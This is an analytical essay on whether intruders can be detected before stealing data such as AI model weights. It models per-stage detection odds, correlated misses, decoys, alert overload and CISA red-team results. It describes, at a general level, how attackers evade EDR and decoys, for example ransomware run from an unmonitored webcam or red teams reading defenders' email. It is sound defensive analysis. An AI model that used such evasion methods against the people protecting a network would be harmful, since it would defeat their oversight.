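The two dilemmas can both be true of the same company. The defender's dilemma is about whether an attacker gets in, and the intruder's dilemma is about whether the attacker finishes without anyone noticing. Securosis' *Force Attacker Perfection*, a short essay from a security research firm, accepts the defender's dilemma when the only aim is to stop the first break-in, but points out that the defender's position changes once the aim is also to detect and contain intruders.

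To combine the claims, multiply the chance of getting in by the chance of then going undetected. Let s be the chance that one campaign succeeds, where a campaign is one complete attempt on a target:

s = [1 − (1 − e)^n] × (1 − d)^k

Here e is again the chance that one possible way in works, and n the number of ways. With 1,000 ways in at 0.1% each, and ten stages at 10% each:

0.632 × 0.349 = 0.22

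The attacker is more likely than not to get in, but has only a 22% chance of completing the theft unnoticed. If d is 1%, the result is 57%, and if d is 20%, it is 7%. The calculation leaves out the possibility that an undetected intruder never reaches the weights, which would lower the chance of theft, and the possibility that a detected intruder gets the data out anyway, which would raise it.

The expression also helps with a practical decision, namely whether to spend the next month closing holes or improving detection.

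| Change | Chance of success if d starts at 10% | Chance of success if d starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 57% |
| Halve the number of ways in | 14% | 36% |
| Double d | 7% | 52% |

Doubling d helps a company more than closing holes if it already detects a fair amount, but less if it detects almost nothing. The two changes won't be equally hard, and for a company starting at 1%, reaching 10% may be quite feasible, because it may only have to start reading the alerts it already receives.

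Repetition helps both sides, but it helps the attacker more, because there are usually far more ways in than stages. A defender with ten stages needs a d of about 9.5% to have a 63% chance of detection, equal to the attacker's chance of entry. Detection at each stage must therefore be nearly a hundred times as likely to succeed as each of the attacker's ways in.

For the intruder's dilemma to give the defender a real advantage, five premises have to hold:

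1. The operation has many stages at which the defender could observe something.
2. The chances of detection are separate, so that missing the intruder at one stage doesn't make a miss at the next more likely.
3. Somebody recognises an alert as the sign of an intruder.
4. The response comes before the theft is complete.
5. Detection really costs the intruder something, and doesn't merely send them back to try again.

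Bejtlich's own wording covers only the start of a response, so it doesn't promise the last two.

### How many stages an intruder needs

Aitel (2014) suggested in *APT* that the best attackers can avoid much of what gives others away. He wrote that a sufficiently advanced attacker doesn't have to be persistent "in any normal sense of the word". Persistence, or keeping access over time, is one of the tactics in MITRE's list, so an attacker who can do without it has less to hide. His example was US National Security Agency (NSA) attack code that Edward Snowden had leaked. Its first part checked the computer for software that blocks suspicious behaviour, and stopped if it found any. Aitel asked readers to imagine being so good that they could abandon a computer they already controlled because its defences made them slightly uneasy.

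Another subscriber, toby (2014), drew a different lesson from the same code in *Re: APT*. He didn't doubt that the NSA could get past such software, but he thought the agency avoided those machines because it feared detection: "that's avoiding consequences, not being amazingly bad-ass". If he was right, even a very capable service will give up working footholds because of the intruder's dilemma.

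Whatever the motive, an intruder who can choose among machines will choose the poorly watched ones. The relevant d is therefore the one along the intruder's route, which may be much lower than the company's average. But an intruder who wants one particular file has less choice. The thieves can skip a well-protected laptop and try another, but they have to reach at least one machine that stores the weights.

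Some evidence suggests that most attacks are short. Verizon's *Unbroken chains* (2019), part of the telecommunications company's yearly report on data breaches, reconstructed the sequence of steps in recorded incidents and found far more short paths than long ones. Black Duck, a software security company, reads Verizon's chart as showing fewer than five steps in the vast majority of breaches. In Verizon's data from simulated attacks, defenders failed to stop short paths substantially more often than long ones. The formula predicts the same pattern. With d at 10%, an intruder has a 66% chance of getting through four stages unnoticed and a 35% chance of getting through ten.

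Verizon's count relies on incomplete data, though. The company had only recently begun collecting this information, many records lacked the detail to trace a path, and its method skips missing parts of a step. The breaches it counted also include employees' mistakes and misuse of their own access, which account for many of the short paths, while hacking often took several steps. Verizon also treats an action and its effect, such as malware that alters a system, as one step. A single step might therefore give a defender several things to notice, so four steps could mean more than four chances of detection.

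Bejtlich's concession that "in most places" it is "quickly game over" after a foothold looks too sweeping, at least for 2026. For its report that year, Verizon mapped the accounts and permissions in real organisations to see where an intruder could go. In 16% of them, an intruder with low-level privileges had at least an 80% chance of reaching a key administrator account, according to *The 2026 Verizon DBIR Stopped Asking How Attackers Get in* (Fruge, 2026). Fruge works for a company that sells this kind of mapping, but the figure is Verizon's. An intruder's chances in the other 84% could still be considerable. However, the mapping shows only which routes exist, and an intruder who follows one still has to log in to systems along the way and may be detected.

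The theft of data from MOVEit users shows how short a real path can be. Companies use MOVEit to exchange large files, often on a server that anyone on the internet can reach. In May and June 2023, the criminal group Clop exploited a zero-day flaw in the program. Kroll's *MOVEit Vulnerability Investigations Uncover Additional Exfiltration Method* (2023) reconstructs two of the thefts. In one, the intruders took about 14 minutes to exploit the server, install a web shell (a small program for controlling a web server through ordinary web requests), connect to it and prepare to copy the files. In the other, they took about 10 minutes. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant, another security company, also found that intruders in some cases stole data within minutes of installing the web shell.

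Clop could work this fast because the files it wanted were on the first machine it entered. In these cases it didn't need a stolen password or lateral movement. Apart from any reconnaissance beforehand, its attacks involved roughly three of the six stages in the theft of model weights: the foothold, finding and collecting the data, and exfiltration. With three stages and d at 10%, an intruder escapes detection 73% of the time.

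Even so, the intruders left plenty of evidence, which Kroll's investigators found afterwards. The copying took several hours and thousands of requests to the web shell. In the first case, MOVEit's own logs showed nothing unusual, but the firewall logs showed large volumes of data going to an unfamiliar address. In the second, the victim had turned on fuller logging, which let the investigators identify most of the stolen files. A short path gives defenders fewer chances to catch an intruder, and as Bejtlich conceded, they can use those chances only if they can see what the intruder is doing.

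The defender also has some control over the number of stages. A company that keeps its valuable files on a server facing the internet gives an intruder a path like Clop's. If it moves them behind several internal barriers, each with its own login and monitoring, the intruder has to pass them all. Securosis recommends this, and compares the result to a heist film in which the thieves must get past obstacles on the way in, inside the building and on the way out. It admits that almost nobody gets the alerting software to work properly without spending a fortune. A barrier without monitoring may still stop or slow an intruder, but the stage it adds has a d of zero, so it doesn't raise the chance of detection.

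## Whether several chances of detection add up

The 35% chance of escaping detection at all ten stages when d is 10% holds only if the stages are independent. In real networks, an intruder who gets past one stage is often more likely to get past the next.

### Why misses go together

Many companies watch every stage with the same product. A common choice is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each computer that records activity and reports or blocks whatever looks malicious. If the product doesn't detect the intruders' remote-control program on the engineer's laptop, it probably won't detect it on the storage server either.

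A stolen account has a similar effect, because a rule that accepts the thieves' first login with the technician's password will probably accept the fifth. The ransomware group Akira often uses Windows' remote desktop feature to move between machines because administrators use it too, according to *Camera off* (2025), the security consultancy S-RM's account of one of the group's attacks.

Missing logs can blind a defender at all the stages at once. If the system that gathers the logs stops working on a Friday evening, an intruder could go from foothold to exfiltration over the weekend without leaving any central record. Companies also leave permanent gaps. In 40% of the incidents that S-RM handled in 2024, the victim had installed EDR to some extent, and the attackers got around it through partial coverage, misconfiguration or a lack of active monitoring. (The consultancy sees only attacks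 that got far enough for somebody to call it, so the 40% isn't a failure rate for EDR.)

A well-funded attacker can also rehearse. An intelligence service can buy the same security product as its target, build a copy of the kind of network it expects, and practise there, where the target can't see its mistakes, until nothing sets off an alert.

### What an average conceals

Suppose half of all intruders are skilled enough that the defender has only a 1% chance of detecting them at each of ten stages, and the other half are clumsy, with a 30% chance at each. The average d is 15.5%. Treating the stages as independent gives a chance of escape of:

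0.845^10 = 0.19

But no intruder actually faces 15.5%. The true figure is the average of the two groups' chances:

(0.99^10 + 0.7^10) / 2 = (0.904 + 0.028) / 2 = 0.47

Nearly half of the intruders escape, two and a half times the share the defender would have predicted. The gap grows with the number of stages.

| Number of stages | Escape predicted from the average d | True escape |
|---|---|---|
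| 1 | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 43% | 56% |
| 10 | 19% | 47% |
| 20 | 3% | 41% |

The later stages achieve little because the early ones have already removed most of the clumsy intruders. The defender catches 15.5% of intruders at the first stage. By the tenth, about 96% of the remaining intruders are skilled, and the defender catches only 2.2% of all who remain. Adding ten more stages with the same monitoring lowers the chance of escape by six percentage points.

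The even split is invented, but the average d gives too low a chance of escape whenever the chance of detection varies from one intruder to another and the stages are otherwise independent. The two halves could also be good and bad weeks at the same company, with the logs working in the good weeks and broken in the bad ones. For a company that mainly fears a state intelligence service, even 47% is too low, because its intruder belongs to the skilled half and escapes 90% of the time.

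### The same problem in backup systems

Engineers who build backup systems met this problem long before security specialists did. Research showed that they could not rely, as they had hoped, on two programs failing independently just because separate teams wrote them for the same job. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in a thousand times would fail together once in a million. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews this research.

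Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published the central result in 1985. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and separate teams tend to stumble over the same ones. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a program picked at random from all those the teams might have written fails on it. For two programs written separately:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence would give. The second measures how much the difficulty varies. It can't be negative, so two such programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and in practice more often. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs. They actually do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as many, because nearly all the failures come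 from two hard inputs.

The formula also applies to an intrusion, with the intruder as the input, two stages as the two programs, and a missed detection as a failure. In the example of skilled and clumsy intruders, the average chance of a miss at one stage is 0.845 and the variance is 0.145², or 0.021. The chance that the defender misses an intruder at both of the first two stages is 0.845² + 0.021 = 0.735. The correction is small for two stages, but for ten it makes up most of the chance that the defender misses the intruder at every stage.

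Repeated chances of detection still help, even when they are not independent. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Likewise, having ten stages instead of one cuts the share of intruders who escape the defender from 84.5% to 47%.

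### Detectors with different weaknesses

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the formula in 1989 to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply it to two intrusion detectors, A and B. If Q_A and Q_B are the shares of attacks that each misses, then:

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the chances that A and B miss a particular attack. The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the chance that both miss is lower than if they missed independently.

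Suppose half of all attacks rely on malicious programs and half on stolen passwords. Detector A misses 10% of the program attacks and 90% of the password attacks, and detector B does the reverse, so each misses half of all attacks. If their misses were independent across all attacks, the two together would miss 25%. Assuming independence only within each kind of attack, they miss 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of each kind. Two detectors like A would miss 1% of the program attacks and 81% of the password attacks, or 41% overall. The covariance between the two detectors' misses is −0.16 for the mixed pair and +0.16 for the matching pair.

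The mixed pair has a further advantage because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, attackers decide how often to use each kind of attack. Against two detectors like A, they would switch to stolen passwords and get through 81% of the time, but switching gains them nothing against the mixed pair.

Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity", and say that each layer of defence should be especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others. So the two detectors with the best individual scores aren't necessarily the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that published tests of detectors often give only an average score, while a buyer choosing a pair needs a separate score for each type of attack.

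The effect is large in the example of skilled and clumsy intruders:

| Change | Share of intruders who escape |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Double d at every stage for both groups | 41% |
| Add one separate detector that catches half of all intruders | 23% |
| Add one separate detector that catches half of the skilled intruders and none of the clumsy ones | 24% |

Adding one detector that fails for different reasons improves detection far more than doubling the performance of ten that fail for the same reason. It hardly matters whether the new detector catches clumsy intruders, since the old ones already do. But every additional detector also adds false positives.

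### The least watched route

An average is also misleading when intruders can choose the poorly watched machines. Suppose there are five routes to the weights, and the chance of escaping detection is 5% on four of them and 60% on the fifth. An intruder who picks a route at random has a 16% chance of escaping detection, but one who knows about the fifth route has a 60% chance.

The defender's dilemma therefore reappears within the intruder's dilemma, because the defender has to watch every route when the intruder needs only one that is badly watched. If the company halves the chance of escape on the four good routes, the average falls to 14%, but the informed intruder's chance stays at 60%. Halving it on the weak route lowers the informed intruder's chance to 30%.

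Akira found such a route in the attack that S-RM describes. The intruders copied data out, then tried to run ransomware, a program that encrypts the victim's files, on a Windows server. The EDR quarantined it at once. The group knew from an earlier scan that the same network had a webcam with serious flaws and a small Linux operating system. The webcam had no EDR, and S-RM doubts that it had room for any. Akira ran its ransomware from the webcam and encrypted files across the network. The traffic between the webcam and the server might have alerted the security team, but nobody was monitoring the webcam.

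The comparison with the original slogan isn't perfect, though, because the intruder has to learn which route is badly watched, and exploring a network also leaves traces. With the numbers above, exploring first is worthwhile unless the defender has more than a 73% chance of catching the intruder doing it. At 73%, the intruder's overall chance of success is 0.27 × 60%, or about 16%, the same as when choosing a route at random. That detection rate is hard to achieve, and an intruder who learns the layout from stolen documents or a bribed employee may not have to explore at all.

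All five routes end at a machine that stores the weights. A separate detector there with a 50% chance of noticing the intruder would cut the informed intruder's chance of going unnoticed from 60% to 30%. A company that can't watch every route equally well should therefore put its most distinctive detectors where the routes meet.

### Decoys and canary files

Most detectors must distinguish an intruder's behaviour from an employee's, which is why a stolen account defeats so many of them. Decoys, such as the fake password and weight file mentioned earlier, avoid this problem because they have no legitimate users. A visit to a fake server is suspicious even if the visitor has the technician's real password. Decoys are therefore good candidates for a detector that fails for different reasons from most others.

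Fake files and passwords are often called canaries. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes one made from an AI model. Some models come in a Python format called Pickle, which can run arbitrary code when somebody loads the file. That is normally a security risk, but NVIDIA's engineers use it by adding a few lines of code that look up a unique internet address. The owner leaves the file where authorised users are unlikely to touch it, under a name like "super_secret_model", and receives an alert if anyone loads it.

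A careful thief could avoid this canary by loading the file on a computer with no internet connection. The alert may also come only after the thief has taken the file along with the real ones. An alert on any attempt to read or copy the fake file would warn a company earlier. It would also work with safer formats such as safetensors, which NVIDIA itself recommends over Pickle.

### Experiments on professional red-teamers

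Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who studies deception for the US government, describes a pilot experiment in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022). A three-person red team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, the team didn't know about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines on their part of the network but drew 83% of the exploits, mainly because they seemed to run an old and vulnerable version of Windows. When the exploits failed, the red-teamers blamed their typing or their tools. On a later visit, the researchers falsely told the team there were decoys, and the team confidently identified some real machines as fakes.

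The pilot had only three participants, who each took part in every condition, so it couldn't show much. A far larger experiment followed, and *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes its design. The researchers recruited 139 professional red-teamers, who each worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines, starting from a foothold. For about half of them, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans almost as real machines would but resisted every exploit. Separately, they warned about half of the participants that there might be deception on the network, which made four groups. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, by Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), analyses the results for 123 people.

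Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit against a real machine. On average, the first alert came within 21 minutes for participants who had no warning and within 12 minutes for those who had one. This is the most encouraging result for the intruder's dilemma, because when one detector catches every intruder, none can evade both it and another detector.

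This result is less surprising than it sounds. The most sensitive alert fired when a participant sent a single packet of data to any decoy, and an ordinary scan of the network contacts every address. Even someone who picked five of the 100 machines at random would have only a 3% chance of avoiding the decoys. Of the commands that contained a machine's address, 52% contained a decoy's, which is about what one would expect if participants couldn't tell decoys from real machines. Few companies will have as many decoys as real machines, as this network did.

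The decoys also seem to have slowed the participants down. Thirteen people in the groups without decoys downloaded valuable files, compared with six in the similarly sized groups with decoys. The difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.055), although the paper's discussion calls it significant. Because the decoys doubled the number of machines on the network, some of the delay may come from having more to look through. Ferguson-Walter acknowledges this, but replies that real decoys work the same way.

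Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys work best when attackers have heard about them, but their evidence is mixed. Participants who were warned about decoys aimed one common attack tool at twice as many of them as those who weren't (3.4 on average against 1.7), but only half as many warned participants tried to log in to one (11 people against 22). They count the first result as wasted effort and the second as slower progress, so either would have supported the conclusion. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a decoy machine).

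The working conditions favoured the defence. Participants faced no live defenders and no penalty for making noise, and they had one day for a task that more than half of them said usually takes a week or more. People who are rushed and have no reason to stay quiet will scan more aggressively than a spy would. But the decoys were simple, and commercial ones that let an intruder appear to succeed might be harder to spot.

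Two later experiments support the same conclusion. In the Moonraker study, which tested deception on individual computers, fewer participants completed their task when deception was present, and those who did took longer. Ferguson-Walter reports that they spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as to real machines.

In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) report on 61 people who each spent two days attacking a simulated small business. The researchers planted lures such as files with tempting names, accounts that looked like administrators', and a previous attacker's notes with a risky shortcut. In one comparison, 22 participants who faced lures directed 50% of their commands at machines on the one working path, while 20 who faced none directed 68%. The participants without lures also got further into the network, but the difference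 was barely significant (p = 0.0495), and most participants never got past the second of twelve levels.

Lures also raised the number of alerts on one important machine, although one of the four lures there appeared to reduce it. Beltz and colleagues ran the groups months apart and improved their equipment between rounds, so the lures may not explain all the differences.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has been trying decoys with real organisations. Results have been positive so far, but the agency warns that a badly run system could create a false sense of security, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise their use of deception. If the warnings in the American experiments did help the defence, some of these organisations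 are missing an easy benefit.

Publicity about the details, however, can help attackers. Before the last visit in the pilot, the researchers gave the red team the decoy system's user guide and marketing material, which is roughly what a well-funded attacker could obtain by buying the product. The team then avoided detection because it knew what triggered an alert, but it had to use older, slower methods and stop sending its own packets across the network. Rehearsal can therefore defeat decoys too, though the attack takes longer. An attacker can't learn through rehearsal which of a particular company's files and machines are fake, since each company decides that for itself, but an employee who has seen the list could pass it on.

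## Whether anyone notices the alert

The chance of detection at one stage, d, is the product of three chances: that software produces an alert, that somebody reads it, and that the reader recognises an intruder. Good software raises only the first, and it can lower the second if it also produces many false positives.

### Why most alerts are false

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), argues that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. In the paper's medical example, a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is right 99% of the time. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the few who are ill. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

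Hostile events on a network are also rare. Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day, of which ten are an intruder's, and its software flags 90% of the hostile events and 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false positives: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are real: 9 / 1,009 = 0.9%

The analysts have to read more than 100 false positives for every real alert. Making the software more sensitive hardly changes this ratio, but lowering the rate of false positives changes it a lot.

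| Change | Alerts per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| Flag every hostile event | 1,010 | 1% |
| Flag 0.01% of harmless events | 109 | 8% |
| Flag 0.001% of harmless events | 19 | 47% |

A large company needs a far lower false-positive rate than any of these. Lockheed Martin counted 1.75 billion events a day, so a rate of 0.1% would produce 1.75 million false positives daily. To keep them to 1,000 a day, the software could flag only one harmless event in 1.75 million. Axelsson warns that the necessary rate may sometimes be impossible to achieve.

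### More alerts than anyone can read

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, 1,009 of them take 168 hours, or the full working day of 21 analysts. Suppose the company's team can read only 100 a day and picks them at random. The chance that a particular hostile event leads to an alert that somebody reads is:

0.9 × 100 / 1,009 = 0.089

If an analyst who reads a real alert recognises it half the time, d is about 4.5%, even though the software flags 90% of hostile events.

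Now suppose the company adopts stricter rules that flag only half of the hostile events but a tenth as many harmless ones. There are 105 alerts a day, and the team can read nearly all of them:

0.5 × 100 / 105 = 0.476

With the same analysts, d rises to 24%. If the ten hostile events are independent stages, the intruder's chance of escaping falls from 63% to 7%. The less sensitive software catches far more intruders because the analysts have time to read its alerts.

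Real teams usually start with the alerts that the software rates most severe, rather than picking at random. This works well if the intruder's actions get high ratings. But many of those actions look like an administrator's ordinary work, so their alerts may get low ratings. If enough false positives are rated more severe, the team will almost certainly never read them.

Analysts who ignore low-rated alerts will miss some real intrusions. In a May 2026 commentary, Tech Jacks Solutions cites a finding that 1% of alerts rated low or informational were real compromises. It calculates that a company with 50,000 alerts a day might have 500 real intrusions among them. That seems much too high, because one intrusion can set off many alerts and some of the 50,000 would have higher ratings. The 1% is more believable, and it is close to the share in the calculation above. But analysts who checked all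 of these alerts would waste their time on 99 in 100. The commentary also cites a 51% rate of false closures, in which EDR software marks a machine as dealt with when it isn't, and analysts typically close the case at that point.

Grouping alerts by machine can help. If 1,000 false positives a day fall at random on 10,000 computers, only one or two computers will have three or more, so an intruder who sets off five on one laptop stands out. But false positives cluster in practice, and an administrator's computer may set off dozens a day for legitimate reasons. An intruder who moves quickly may also set off only one or two alerts on each machine. And grouping works only if all the alerts reach the same people.

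### A Tale of Two SOCs

The best public evidence on how working SOCs handle alerts comes from CISA's red-team assessments. In August 2026 the agency published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, an advisory about two tests it ran at the same time and with similar methods, one on an unnamed government organisation and the other on an unnamed water utility.

At the government organisation, the red team found a web application that still had its default passwords, and used it to send phishing emails from an internal address. This got them onto four workstations. A badly configured certificate service then let an ordinary user request a certificate in an administrator's name. With such a certificate, the team could take over the domain, the central system that decides which accounts may log in to what. They also reached three sensitive business systems and the organisation's cloud accounts, partly by using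 passwords and keys stored unencrypted.

ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), which quotes the advisory at length, reports that the team then took screenshots and recorded keystrokes on the SOC analysts' workstations, and read the SOC's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them.

Accounts of the test differ on whether anyone at the organisation noticed the attack. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary from the water industry's body for sharing security information, says the organisation never did. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), it "did not detect any of it", although the same article mentions a real alert that analysts dismissed. The passage of CISA's text that ComplianceHub.Wiki reproduces shows that the software detected the intrusion but nobody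 at the organisation recognised it. The SOC "received medium- and low-severity EDR alerts related to the red team activity" and didn't respond to them. Thousands of false positives, many with a higher severity, obscured them.

Analysts did look at one of the real alerts, which concerned a server the organisation used to manage software on its other computers. They discussed the alert in a chat, couldn't work out who owned the server or what it was for, and closed the alert as a false positive. When 99 alerts in 100 are false, closing an unclear one is nearly always the right decision, so analysts who can't quickly check a suspicion will tend to dismiss real alerts too.

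Checking was harder because the organisation had divided its security work among several SOCs with different EDR products. CISA found that their staff neither talked to each other nor saw each other's tools, as quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026). The analysts also had no written procedure for escalating problems (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*), so they waited when in doubt.

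At the water utility, three employees clicked on phishing links. Each time, the EDR software raised a medium-severity alert because a program had loaded an unexpected file. SOC staff isolated the three workstations after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which cut off the red team's access. The government organisation ignored some alerts rated at least as high as these.

WaterISAC attributes the utility's success to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, not to a bigger budget. As an industry body, it has an interest in showing that a utility in its sector can do well without spending more. But CISA similarly blames the government organisation's failure on untuned alerts and analysts with little authority, so WaterISAC's explanation is probably right.

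### What happened after the utility's success

CISA then tested how far an intruder could get from a foothold that the utility's SOC had missed. Utility staff who knew about the test ran the red team's program on an ordinary internal machine. The red team then compromised the domain from this granted foothold, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026).

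The utility did much worse after that. The red team found an unencrypted password in a file on a server, and it belonged to an account with far more permissions than it needed. They used the account to copy password data from a domain controller, one of the servers that run the domain, and could then impersonate users throughout the network. In the end they had full control of the domain and could read every employee's email from the public internet.

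The defenders caught some of this. The team reached a gateway machine next to the utility's industrial control systems, but their program couldn't connect to its server because the machine had no outbound internet access. The SOC quarantined the machine. When the team used a stolen account to log in to the cloud, an automated alert led staff to block the account. Other alerts picked up the team's cloud reconnaissance tool and an unusual number of requests for data, but Paganini notes that these came after the team had gained access.

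At the utility, a real intruder who had sent the same three emails would have lost all three footholds within 20 minutes and had to start again. But after the test resumed, catching the team on one machine or blocking one account wasn't enough, because they had others. The early detections were so valuable because the team had no other access yet.

The utility's SOC therefore seems to have had a high d for one kind of foothold and a much lower d for the misuse of stolen passwords. It would be wrong to conclude from the final result that the SOC made no difference, or from the first 20 minutes that the utility was secure. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) draws a similar distinction between stopping the first foothold and protecting the accounts and permissions behind it.

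### Provocations that drew no response

The government organisation's failure had a precedent. CISA (2023) describes a three-month test in 2022 at a large organisation that runs critical infrastructure at many sites in the United States. This organisation was good at closing holes. The red team found no service that it could easily exploit among more than three million internet addresses, and it couldn't crack any of the passwords of 610 service accounts, which programs use to log in. So it turned to phishing. It wrote to seven employees, built a rapport with some of them and invited them to a virtual meeting. Two downloaded and ran a malicious file.

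From those footholds the team took over the domain controller and spread to several sites. A request for a second proof of identity kept them out of one sensitive system, and they ran out of time before they could try their plan for another. CISA lists ten kinds of activity in this phase that gave the defenders a chance to detect the team, including the phishing, forged login credentials and unusual connections to outside servers. There is no sign that the defenders caught any of them. If d were 26%, defenders would miss ten independent chances in a row only 5% of the time, so the organisation's true d was probably lower.

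The team then tried to get caught by staging 13 events that a SOC ought to notice, but ten drew no reaction. Nobody responded when the team sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside system, locked several administrators out of their accounts, or created new accounts and made them domain administrators.

The other three events did get a response. Someone isolated a computer that was collecting a list of every account and machine in the domain and sent it for forensic examination. Antivirus software deleted a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. CISA overlooks these responses when it states in its summary that the organisation didn't detect the team even when the team tried to provoke a response. Still, only the isolation of the computer looks like the work of a SOC that had spotted an intruder itself.

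The team had made these events as conspicuous as possible, and a thief would avoid most of them, so 3 out of 13, or 23%, is not a good estimate of the organisation's d. With a d that high, an intruder going through ten stages would have only a 7% chance of escaping.

### Five months in a federal agency

In its long SILENTSHIELD tests of federal agencies, CISA imitates a foreign state without warning the defenders. In early 2023, its red team entered one agency through an unpatched web server and, separately, through phishing. A former employee had left behind an old file of administrators' passwords, which helped the team take over the whole Windows domain. The team also crossed into the network of another organisation that the agency's systems trusted.

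After meeting its first objectives, the team switched to a wider range of tools, including some typical of less skilled attackers, to attract attention. Five months into the test, the SOC still didn't appear to be investigating, so CISA told it about the test. Earlier, a bug in one of the team's remote-control programs had caused 8 GB of continuous traffic one afternoon, and the agency's tools didn't classify it as unusual.

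The EDR software did better than you would guess from the 8 GB. It detected and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the program from the first phishing email, but reading its alerts wasn't always part of the analysts' daily routine. According to CISA, the SOC identified new attempts at lateral movement once it made reading the alerts a regular task. This is some evidence that a company with a very low d can raise it by reading the alerts it already gets.

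Some of the agency's system administrators noticed strange behaviour on the network and spent weeks looking into it, but the SOC knew nothing about it. The red team watched the administrators search for its files, reinstalled its software elsewhere and carried on. Staff also discussed their investigations using accounts in the domain that the team controlled, so an intruder reading their messages could learn of a detection almost as soon as they did.

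CISA advises the agency to let only designated accounts, working from specific machines, administer critical servers, partly because this greatly reduces the noise. It also reduces the base-rate problem. Suppose such a server records only 1,000 events a day, one of them hostile. Software that flags 90% of hostile events and 0.1% of harmless ones would raise an average of 0.9 real alerts and about one false positive a day. About 47% of the alerts would be real, compared with 0.9% when the same software monitors the whole network. A company that can't read every alert can still read all those from a few servers restricted this way.

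CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) covers another test, requested by a critical infrastructure organisation. This time, CISA reports, the defenders found evidence of the red team's first activity but didn't act on it promptly. Cyble's *CISA and EPA Reports Find Concerning Critical Infrastructure Vulnerabilities* describes two other problems from the same advisory. Defenders left alerts unread, and the red team stayed for several months on old machines that had no EDR. More analysts might have solved the problem of unread alerts, but they couldn't have helped with machines that raised none.

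### How much the tests can show

These four advisories cover five organisations, which is too few to estimate how often SOCs in general notice an intruder. The sample isn't random either. CISA can examine a federal agency's systems without asking, but the critical infrastructure tests are mostly voluntary, and an organisation that asks for one may take security more seriously than others or may already suspect a problem. Starks (2026) notes in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that CISA rarely publishes its results. It may prefer to publish the most instructive cases, which could well be worse than usual.

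The two tests of 2026 are the closest to a controlled comparison, but they differed in more than the quality of the SOCs. The government organisation's employees received phishing emails from an internal address, which they had more reason to trust. The utility's three catches all came from the same kind of alert, so they provide little more evidence than one catch would. Even three independent successes out of three would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

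It is also unclear how the utility would have done against a state intelligence service. CISA's team didn't need a zero-day exploit at either organisation. An intruder who had rehearsed against the utility's EDR product might have found a way to load the program without setting off the alert that saved the utility.

Red-team tests have an advantage over the known thefts because a red team records everything it does, so it is possible to count the actions that nobody noticed. Individual cases can also disprove sweeping claims. The government organisation received alerts about the intruders and still lost its domain, and the utility's employees clicked on three malicious links without giving the red team a lasting foothold.

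A company can estimate its own d by running small tests regularly. ComplianceHub.Wiki suggests imitating about ten intruder techniques each quarter and recording separately whether an alert fired and whether an analyst acknowledged it. That would give about 40 results a year. If the SOC recognised four of the 40, the best estimate of d would be 10%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. An intruder's chance of passing ten independent stages undetected would be 74% at the low end of that range and 6% at the high end.

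## Whether the response comes in time

An analyst who recognises an intruder still has to act before the data is gone. Early on 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked the plane, told ground control, and landed in Geneva at 6:02. Detecting the hijacking was easy, but the Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it didn't operate before 8:00 on weekdays.

### Time-based security

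Winn Schwartau, a security specialist, put this problem into a formula. He dates the idea to 1994 in the slides for a talk, *Analogue Network Security*, and published it in a journal as *Time-based security explained* (1998). A defence holds if:

P > D + R

P is the time an attacker needs to overcome the barriers, D the time the defender needs to detect the attack, and R the time the defender needs to respond. (D is a length of time, unlike the probability d.)

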